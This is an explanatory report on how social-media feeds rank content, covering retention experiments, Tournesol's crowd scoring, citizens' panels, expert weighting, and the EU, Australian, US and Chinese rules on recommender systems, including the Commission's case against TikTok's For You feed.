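A company may accept all this and still object that a higher-quality feed would lose users to a competitor. Engagement ranking does keep people on a platform. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than those with the ranked feed. But a chronological feed ignores quality as well as engagement, so this figure doesn't show how adding explicit judgments to a ranked feed would affect usage.

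The usual reply is that people eventually tire of a feed they don't value. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platform executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. But gains in retention can take too long to show up in a short test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform loses 2% of its users every month, and that a better feed would reduce this to 1.9% but each user would spend 1% less time on it. A two-week test would reject the better feed because total use would be lower at first. The better feed would overtake the old one in total use after about ten months, and would take nearly two years to make up the time lost before that.

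Few tests run long enough to show the lasting effects of a ranking change. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter, and many tie employees' performance targets to engagement. The few long tests on record suggest that ranking for quality can reduce use at first but increase it later. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and begun to rise. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, a change that mainly affected clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

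Those tests were about junk, which almost nobody defends after clicking on it. The commercial case for following people's judgments about what is good for the world is much weaker. Several platforms at the workshop said privately that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but other surveys were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the link. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers about whether a video was worth someone's time, or matched their interests, did not help predict whether that person would return the next day. One day is too short a period to refute the reply, but the result gives a company little reason to prefer those questions to one about coming back. Companies also choose which tests to publish, and they are more likely to write about a successful feature than one that lost them users.

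Stray's experiment is useful because the researchers had no platform to promote. Their algorithms reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X, except for Diverse Approval, which reduced use there. The team can't explain the pattern, but the results show that a feed designed for a purpose other than engagement needn't reduce use everywhere. X's own ranking may not have been the best for keeping people on X.

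Retaining users still differs from giving them a worthwhile feed, as the model of two selves predicts. A company that adds explicit judgments to improve retention has a reason to stop once further improvement starts to reduce visits. Facebook did roughly this with posts its users considered bad for the world.

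## Whose judgments should count?

A ranking built on explicit judgments reflects only the people who give them. Hoang and colleagues expected Tournesol to attract too many young, technically minded men, and in their 2021 data a few contributors had made most of the comparisons.

Tournesol limits how much a busy contributor can influence any one video's score. In 2021, somebody who had compared a video $R$ times had a weight of $R/(3+R)$ in its score, so three comparisons gave half the maximum weight and nine gave three quarters. But the limit applies to each video separately, so a person who judges 1,000 videos still influences many more scores than one who judges five. Busy contributors also largely decide which videos get a score.

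### Reweighting a skewed panel

Pollsters correct a skewed sample by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 80 of a site's 100 contributors are under 40, but only 40% of the population is. Each younger contributor then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the younger contributors rate a video about pensions 1 on average and the older ones rate it 4, the plain average is 1.6 and the reweighted average is 2.8.

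The correction makes the result less precise, because 20 people now supply 60% of it. The reweighted panel provides as much information as 50 people with equal weights, according to the standard formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is each person's weight.

Hoang and colleagues suggested giving stronger voting rights to people from underrepresented communities, based on details contributors report about themselves. Such reweighting also rewards lying, since in the example a 25-year-old who claimed to be 70 would gain six times the influence. Tournesol's 2024 software does not reweight by age or sex.

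Reweighting also can't supply a view that nobody on the panel holds. If no contributor has worked on a farm, no weighting can reveal what farmers think of a video about pesticides. The same problem exists within groups, because older people who join a website for comparing videos probably differ from other older people. Giving them a weight of 3 uses their judgments to represent pensioners who have never heard of the site.

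### When a fair sample still fails a minority

Even a panel that matches the population can serve some groups badly. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used data from 16,221 Americans who had rated the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and said which ones a site should remove. The researchers simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these people, with one randomly chosen member deciding on each comment. They then measured how much the removals reduced the average toxicity each group perceived.

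As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. When the team matched the US population, Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, and lesbian, gay and bisexual users got a smaller reduction than other users. That second gap closed only when lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up more than about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population.

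These figures come from a simulation of removal, not ranking, and the comments were chosen to include many that people disagree about, so real gaps may be smaller. The published intervals cover only random variation between simulation runs. But the basic problem is hard to avoid, because a small group with unusual standards makes few of the decisions even when it has its fair share of seats.

Scoring rules that favour consensus help minorities demote videos, but not promote them. With Tournesol's 20% quantile, a fifth of contributors can keep a video's score low. But suppose a tenth of contributors give a video about their own regional language a 5 and everyone else gives it a 0. The median and the 20% quantile are both 0, so the video never rises in the ranking, although nobody objects to it.

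One remedy is to choose the panel's composition openly. Chen and Lee point to "jury learning", in which a designer specifies which groups a model should reflect and in what proportions. This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to defend giving one group more seats than would be proportionate to its size.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Tournesol's developers object that companies run today's algorithms unilaterally and opaquely, and they respond by letting any community score content together. Openness is also practical, since volunteers will do a lot of tedious work. However, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* points out that people who can moderate through Community Notes don't necessarily choose to.

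Selecting people by lottery removes much of that self-selection. Aviv Ovadya, who also proposed bridging-based ranking, argued for this approach in the Belfer Center's 2021 *Towards Platform Democracy*. Ovadya argued that neither chief executives nor partisan governments should decide questions such as what recommendation systems reward. Online referendums had failed because very few people voted. In Facebook's 2012 vote on its own rules, about 670,000 of a billion users took part, but the result was binding only if 30% did.

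Ovadya's alternative is a "platform assembly", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used to debate abortion. In an example about political advertising, Facebook would pay an independent organisation to select about 100 people who reflect the population. Over several weekends they would hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the question in small groups and vote. Facebook would promise in advance to adopt any proposal with, say, 70% support, and to explain why if it rejected one with more than 50%.

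Meta has tried part of this. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* describes how about 250 users in five countries met online in 2022 to discuss misleading climate posts. Facebook supplied the options they voted on, would not say publicly which ones the users chose, and promised only to consider the result. The sample was also only about 50 people per country, so an option that half of a country's users favoured could easily have got anywhere from 36% to 64% of the vote.

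Meta has since held larger Community Forums, including one with 1,545 people in 2023, and says a forum on harassment helped bring an automatic muting tool to its virtual worlds. Later forums discussed chatbots, AI agents and, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), wearable devices. The climate forum came closest to the subject of ranking, but participants in these forums were never asked how the main feed should order posts.

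Lotteries can also be used to choose juries for single cases. Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed "digital juries", in which randomly chosen users discuss a disputed post or vote on it without conferring. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) reports that users found this fairer than platforms' existing procedures. It also describes a study that gave the same jury similar cases twice. Juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because the first majority to form tended to persuade the other jurors.

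An assembly can't score 35,000 videos in a few weekends. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes the easier method of surveying representative samples of citizens about the public value of news and using their answers to reorder recommendations. The project had not yet run its survey when the proposal appeared.

### People with a stake in the decision

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues gave a charity's decisions to the people they affected. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to choose which organisation receives each food donation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, puts the number of possible recipients in the hundreds.

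The participants were employees, donors, volunteers and representatives of recipient organisations. Each built a model of their own views by comparing pairs of possible recipients or by writing scoring rules for factors such as distance and poverty. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the recipients. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the system combines these rankings by the Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it.

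Participants also said how much each group's models should count, and gave the charity's own staff the most. Such weights can decide the result. Suppose a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Staff rank a pantry first, a school second and a shelter third, while recipients and volunteers both rank them the other way round:

| Weights (staff, recipients, volunteers) | Pantry | School | Shelter |
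|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Participants felt confident that their models represented them, and *WeBuildAI* reports that the process made the algorithm fairer. Using the same process on YouTube would be much harder. The charity could list nearly everyone involved, and those people shared a goal. A video about immigration affects its viewers, its maker, advertisers, and immigrants who never watch it, and they would disagree about the weights as strongly as about the video.

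### Experts and Condorcet's theorem

Hoang and colleagues suggested giving experts more voting rights on technical topics such as vaccination, especially when misconceptions are common. They connect this to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer, an odd number $n$ of people vote, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

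$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. A large enough crowd of mediocre judges therefore beats one expert who is right 80% of the time.

A group can do better still by weighting its members' votes. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that the best weight for a person who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An expert who is right 80% of the time should count 3.4 times as much as an amateur who is right 60% of the time, and somebody who is right half the time should get no weight.

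When $p$ is below one half, the theorem implies that adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. If a misconception is so common that each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Hoang and colleagues have this case in mind.

It also fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a fifth of questions everyone has read the same misleading article and gets the answer wrong, and on the rest each person is independently right 75% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but no crowd, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time. Experts can share errors too, since they read the same journals. Discussion can help or hurt, because jurors may correct each other or follow the first confident speaker.

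Finally, the theorem applies only to questions with a right answer. Whether a video describes a vaccine trial correctly is such a question, but whether millions of people should watch it depends partly on what else deserves their time. It therefore makes sense for Tournesol to use expert weights for the criterion "reliable and not misleading", but not for the main question of what the site should recommend. Even for that criterion, someone has to decide who the experts are, and measuring their accuracy requires some questions with known answers.

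### A separate ranking for each user

All of these proposals produce a shared ranking. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware" instead. Independent companies or charities would rank a platform's content, and each user would choose which one to use. The group wanted to take editorial power away from a few companies without giving it to governments.

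Bluesky has offered something close to this since 2023. Anyone can run a custom feed on their own server, which sends Bluesky an ordered list of posts for its app to display. Users can follow several feeds and switch between them. Tournesol's browser extension offers a more limited version of this on YouTube.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users choose among audited algorithms, edit them and compare the resulting feeds side by side. Communities could also publish feeds based on shared values, and users could vote each day on temporary priorities such as local news. The team has not tested these design ideas on a working platform.

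Middleware has practical problems. The legal scholar Daphne Keller noted in 2021 that each provider would need to pay for its own moderation. A provider would also need to see the private posts of a user's friends in order to rank them, although the friends had never agreed to that.

The objection in principle to letting people adjust their own recommendations is that what they watch also affects others. A parent who watches false claims about measles vaccines may put a neighbour's baby at risk, and an election result binds even people who ignored the campaign. Ovadya argues that individual control leaves such collective problems unsolved. Few users change the settings, and those most drawn to extremism may use them to find more of it.

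The argument is strong for vaccines but weak for comedy. It also depends on society-wide effects that the experiments on feeds have not measured. Where it holds, it justifies giving the public a say in what a platform shows people unprompted, which is different from limiting what they may look for. A shared ranking could therefore be the default, with middleware for anyone who wants something else. Few people change a default, so the shared ranking would still reach most users.

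### First reactions and volitions

People can disagree with themselves as well as with each other. Hoang and colleagues use "volition" for what a person would prefer to prefer, as opposed to what they instinctively want. A contributor might instinctively favour a video that mocks an opponent and, after thinking about its effects on millions of viewers, wish they had chosen another.

The response times and slider movements that Tournesol recorded are weak evidence of contributors' volitions by themselves. Someone who takes two minutes may be thinking hard or may be distracted, and a bot can easily imitate the delay. A better test would be to ask some contributors to repeat a comparison a week later, after reading the best arguments on both sides, and check which of them gave the same answer.

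Citizens' assemblies try to produce volitions directly, by giving people time and information. *Towards Platform Democracy* cites research in which deliberation made judgments more consistent with the values people hold after reflection. But whoever picks the speakers and briefing papers can influence the conclusions people reach. Someone who dislikes an answer may also dismiss it as a mere reaction. A site can reduce both risks by helping people reconsider and then counting what they say, instead of guessing what they would have said.

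### Public and private judgments

Tournesol's private judgments are meant to protect people from retaliation, for example by an employer criticised in a video, but the privacy is incomplete. Tournesol's developers acknowledge that their scores lack differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results reveal almost nothing about any one person. An outsider could run the published software on the public judgments and compare the results with the site's scores. Any difference would come mostly from private judgments. If a company knew that only one of its employees was likely to have rated an obscure video about its safety record, the difference could identify that employee.

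Public judgments are easier to buy than private ones because the buyer can check them. Elections use secret ballots partly to prevent people from selling their votes. Tournesol gives private judgments half weight, which discourages manipulation by hidden groups of accounts but makes bought judgments more valuable. Community Notes publishes ratings under pseudonyms so that researchers can look for suspicious patterns without knowing names, though a long enough record of someone's ratings may still reveal who they are.

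### Who sets the rules

Tournesol's volunteers judge videos, but its developers chose the rules that turn those judgments into scores. They set the 20% quantile, the half weight for private judgments and the zero point of the scale. Changing the quantile alone can reverse the order of two videos.

The developers chose several settings by looking at how the scores were distributed. They had not systematically collected users' opinions, though several active users liked the results. Anyone who dislikes the rules can change them in a copy of the software. The copy would have the public comparisons but not the private ones, and it would start without an audience.

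This division of labour is common. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and found that most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can even hold back social justice. A parent can rank the schools on a list but can't use the ranking to ask for better schools nearby. Similarly, a Tournesol contributor can say which of two videos deserves more viewers, but not that YouTube should stop playing the next video automatically.

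A citizens' assembly would be better suited to deciding these questions than to judging individual videos. A hundred people could spend a weekend deciding whether a fifth of contributors should be able to hold a video down in the ranking, and volunteers could then apply the rule to thousands of videos. The assembly's decision would need to bind the platform. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls Meta's forums a promising first step, but Meta still chooses the topics and decides what to do with the answers.

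### What people accept as fair

Most evidence on this point concerns moderation rather than ranking. People tend to like a procedure that gives them the result they wanted. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, a survey experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, found that agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on whether users saw a decision as legitimate.

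Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, dealt with this by asking 3,000 Americans to imagine that they disagreed with the decision. Participants rated different bodies that might decide whether a post was harmfully misleading. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were as follows, for panels of three that did not discuss the case:

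| Who decides | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative laypeople | 3.4 |
| Users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

The head of the company scored no higher for legitimacy than a coin flip. Lay panels scored higher when they had 30 members instead of three, when members had to pass a test of news knowledge, and when members could discuss the case. A representative panel with all three features scored 4.2, the same as the experts. Expanding it to 3,000 members did not raise the score further, so a site like Tournesol probably can't win acceptance just by adding contributors.

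An earlier survey about Facebook, summarised by Stanford HAI, also found that people preferred expert panels to juries. Participants considered algorithms the most impartial option but less legitimate than experts, so they evidently judged legitimacy by more than impartiality.

Republicans and Democrats both rated experts above basic lay panels. But Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the opposite. The parties seem to disagree more about who the experts are than about the value of knowledge, since Republicans also saw lay panels as more legitimate when members had to pass a knowledge test. A citizens' assembly that questions experts and then makes its own decision might satisfy both parties, but the survey did not offer that combination.

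## What does the law require of ranking systems?

The EU, Australia and several American states require platforms to explain their ranking, let users opt out of it, or reduce the harm it does. China also directs what platforms promote. No major jurisdiction seems to require platforms to rank content by what the public judges worth seeing.

### The ranking rules in the Digital Services Act

The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Five of its articles matter most for ranking, and some require far more than others.

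Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers every platform with a recommender system, except those run by small companies. The platform must describe the main parameters of its ranking in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. If it offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them at any time, from the screen where the content appears. A company can comply without publishing its weights, so X's August 2026 release went well beyond the requirement.

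The other four articles apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 38, each of their recommenders must have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The article doesn't specify what should replace the profile. TikTok's version shows generally popular videos, so it still ranks by engagement, but uses everyone's engagement instead of the user's own. A platform could also fill this feed with videos that score well on Tournesol, since the shared scores are the same for every user.

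An EU official said that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the option of a non-personalised feed, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian report based on one by Politico. If that share applies to the 170 million EU users mentioned in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), about 340,000 people in the EU use it.

Some users may not know the feed exists. In May 2026 Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram steer people away from it. The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems* reports that the regulator is looking for designs that make a choice hard to find or use ("dark patterns"), which Article 25 forbids. The regulator is also checking whether users can easily select and change their recommender, as Article 27 requires. Meta denies any breach.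 If the regulator finds one, it could fine Meta up to 6% of turnover.

Articles 34 and 35 are much more powerful because they apply to the default feed. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental wellbeing. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include changes to the recommender. Very large platforms must also undergo independent audits, according to the University of Luxembourg.

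These duties extend to politics. In December 2024 the Commission opened a case on whether TikTok had properly handled risks to Romania's presidential election, including coordinated manipulation of its recommender, as Gazeta de Cluj's *Comisia Europeană investighează TikTok pentru încălcarea legii privind serviciile digitale* reported. The articles don't define what a good feed is. A platform first decides which risks it has and what to do about them, and the Commission then argues that the platform did too little.

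Outsiders need data to check any of this, so Article 40 lets researchers study public posts and, if a national regulator approves their project, the platform's internal data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were giving researchers inadequate access, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. The Commission fined X €120 million that December, partly for the same failing. Internal data could answer some questions that experiments on volunteers have left open, because platforms hold years of results from their own tests. But researchers can't use Article 40 to make a platform run a new test, such as changing the ranking for a whole city.

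### TikTok and the weight of viewing time

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches Articles 34 and 35. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that one said the case was "addressing a business model".

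*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from the European Commission, describes a loop in which people get more of a type of video the more they interact with it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to SCL, the Commission believes this can increase anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders. TikTok had noticed some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission thinks it did not analyse them properly.

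The Commission considers two of TikTok's safeguards ineffective. The measures to diversify recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. Tapping "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. An example with invented numbers shows what the first two changes could do. Suppose a video's score is 0.01 for each predicted second of viewing, minus twice the predicted probability that the user taps "not interested". The algorithm predicts that a user will watch a video about extreme dieting for 40 seconds, with a 5% chance of the tap, and a cooking video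 for 20 seconds, with a 1% chance.

| Rule | Dieting video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| "Not interested" weighted at −6 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Viewing time removed | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Either change puts the cooking video first. But most people on TikTok watch far more than they tap, so the company would know much less about them without data on viewing time. The two demands may also conflict, because platforms have to estimate most people's explicit preferences from their behaviour, as Meta did with its surveys, and TikTok may find this harder without that data.

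Asking users for their preferences won't help everyone either. A teenager with an eating disorder may like dieting videos or ask for more of them, so the diversity measures matter more for that user than the button does.

An official told journalists that the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, Világgazdaság reports. If the official meant evidence that ranking makes people ill, that evidence remains poor. But Article 34 covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so the Commission only has to show that TikTok handled a foreseeable risk badly, which is easier than showing that the feed made a particular person ill. The company's internal documents may provide much of the evidence.

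In a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company can now examine the evidence and reply in writing. It can also propose changes, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. The Commission will also consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

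This was the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking the DSA, and it had not yet fined the company. One of the earlier cases, on advertising, ended in binding commitments. A final decision on the feed would matter beyond TikTok because the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

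The November findings concern what TikTok shows people, while earlier findings from February concern how it keeps them watching. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, which together put users into "autopilot mode". This resembles the model in which an impulsive self keeps watching after a reflective self has had enough. The Commission found that TikTok had ignored warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks, including at night. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

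### Australia's choice of feed

Australia has gone further than the EU in presenting users with a choice of feed. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill, which includes a rule called "My Feed, My Way". The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that the law takes effect in twelve months.

When the government published its draft in September, Albanese and Wells explained in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, either personalised recommendations or only the accounts they follow. The notification could matter more than the choice itself, because it would reach people who would never open a menu, and a menu is where platforms in the EU can leave the alternative.

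Given the choice, many users may still keep the algorithm. A media researcher told The Standard that in a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. That is a hundred times the share who have chosen TikTok's alternative, though people often say they will change a setting and don't. An expert quoted by Scimex criticised the all-or-nothing choice because some people would like a few recommendations alongside posts from the accounts they follow.

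The rest of the law requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Goel (2026) reports in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* that platforms must submit risk assessments at least once a year and that Australians can sue them for breaches that cause loss or damage. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater. The Senate passed the bill 36 to 23, with the conservative opposition voting against it, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*.

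Such a law is hard to write. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) defined a "recommender feature" as anything that selects material using information associated with a user's account. A list of followed accounts is such information, so the definition, read literally, would have covered the feed of followed accounts that the government was offering as the alternative.

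### American feeds, juries and the First Amendment

The United States has no federal law like the DSA, but several states have restricted feeds for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both define this roughly as a feed that selects content using information about the user or the user's device. Feeds of accounts a child has asked to follow are generally allowed. A ranking by shared scores is probably allowed too, because it would be the same for every child.

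NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand, including the rule on feeds. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which were still only proposed in September 2025. In November 2026 Google, Meta and TikTok sued over another California law, which bars platforms from giving under-16s access to "addictive features", according to Engadget.

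In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said that compulsive use of their apps since childhood had damaged her mental health. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and Google said they would appeal. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers built the case around design features such as infinite scroll. The verdict doesn't require any particular way of ranking content, but it gives companies a financial reason to change those features, particularly as thousands of similar claims are waiting.

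Whether a state may regulate ranking directly depends on whether ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms could moderate political content. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to compile a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions. The majority expressly left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, without applying any standards about content.

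A feed that gives people more of whatever they click on may have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection, and the appeals court in the California case thought such a feed was probably not expressive. A platform that chose to rank by people's explicit judgments of what is worth seeing would have a stronger claim, since it would be applying a standard of its own. But a state law forcing platforms to rank this way would conflict with *Moody*. American law therefore leaves some room to restrict engagement ranking but very little to prescribe a replacement.

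Companies take some risk when they claim ranking as their own speech. In August 2024 another federal appeals court considered a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had imitated a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned that Section 230 doesn't protect recommendations if they are TikTok's own speech, and let much of the lawsuit proceed. Other courts have interpreted Section 230 more broadly, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

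### China tells platforms what to promote

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, before the DSA applied to anyone, and many of them resemble the EU's. Platforms must explain the basic principles of their algorithms, give users an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics, and avoid designs that cause addiction. Users can also choose or delete the tags the platform has attached to them.

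But China's rules also require platforms to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", officials' term for uplifting content that supports the Communist Party's line. Platforms must put this content in the most prominent positions, such as home pages, trending searches and pop-up windows. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also leads online censorship. In late 2024 the regulator launched a campaign that included orders to prevent "information cocoons", its term for filter bubbles.

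A platform can satisfy almost everything in the first list and still be an instrument of the state. A Chinese user can switch off personalisation to avoid being profiled, but then sees whatever the platform shows everybody, which officials can influence more easily than millions of individual feeds.

### Whose preferences the laws protect

The Commission's demands on TikTok come closest to supporting ranking by explicit judgment, but they concern what each person wants to see, not which videos deserve a wide audience. Australia's choice of feed and the American laws also concern what individuals, or their parents, want for their own feeds.

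Some provisions point towards collective judgment. The DSA's preamble encourages very large platforms to involve users' representatives, affected groups and independent experts when they assess risks and design remedies, but a preamble creates no duty. A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to explain how they assess users' views of the quality of content, but it doesn't require them to use a good method or give those views any particular weight.

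A platform could meet its duties under Article 35 with bridging, a panel of citizens or scores from a site like Tournesol, if it could show that the method reduces a risk. The DSA leaves the details to the company, including whom to ask, what to ask them and how to keep out fake accounts. A company could word its questions in the way that interferes least with its business and still tell regulators that it had consulted the public.

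### Free speech and the danger of state control

Critics fear that these laws, meant to protect people from harm, will become a way to control lawful speech. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued that the September draft gave politicians sweeping powers over news and political debate. The US ambassador said the final law would push platforms to censor lawful speech. PPC Land reports that American officials have made similar complaints about EU enforcement and have threatened tariffs.

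In response to part of this criticism, the government removed a power in the September draft that would have let the communications minister add to the list of harmful material by decree. According to Head Topics' *Australians to gain right to sue social media companies*, the bill that went to the Senate still let the minister decide which design features have negative effects on behaviour. The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey objected that parliament was needlessly handing its own responsibility to the government. Her objection is sound whatever one thinks of the current minister, because future ministers would have the same power.

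How dangerous a rule is depends on what it regulates. A ban on ranking by viewing time applies equally to a socialist and a nationalist, while an order to promote "mainstream values" doesn't. The TikTok case falls in between. The Commission suggested remedies that don't depend on a video's opinions, but it identified the harm by subject. A cautious company might respond by hiding every video about depression, including people's accounts of their recovery. Heavy fines make this more likely, since companies are rarely penalized for removing too much.

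UTS (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint about the Australian draft, that its duty of care probably wouldn't extend to risks to democracy, elections or freedom of expression, all of which the DSA covers. A narrow law gives the government fewer excuses to interfere in politics, but it also does little about ranking's influence on what citizens know.

The case for public accountability is that platforms already have power over what people see and, without such laws, needn't explain how they use it. European law requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, which companies can challenge in court. Because the Commission both investigates and decides, these protections are weaker than a trial before an independent judge, but much stronger than those users get from a platform.

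These arguments give fairly strong support to laws on disclosure, researchers' access and a real choice of feed. They give much less support to a law that specifies which content should rank highly, because that content may be about the officials who write the law.

A law on collective judgment could avoid some of this danger by setting only the procedure. It might require very large platforms to offer a feed ranked by a panel chosen by lot, publish the questions and anonymised results, and let outsiders recalculate the scores. It could also bar ministers from choosing or overruling the panel. Starting with an optional feed would limit the damage from mistakes, but few people would probably see it, since only 0.2% choose TikTok's alternative. Making the feed the default would reach far more people, but it would also give a government far more reason to interfere with the lottery or the questions.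 A rule against such interference would offer little protection where the government also controls the courts.
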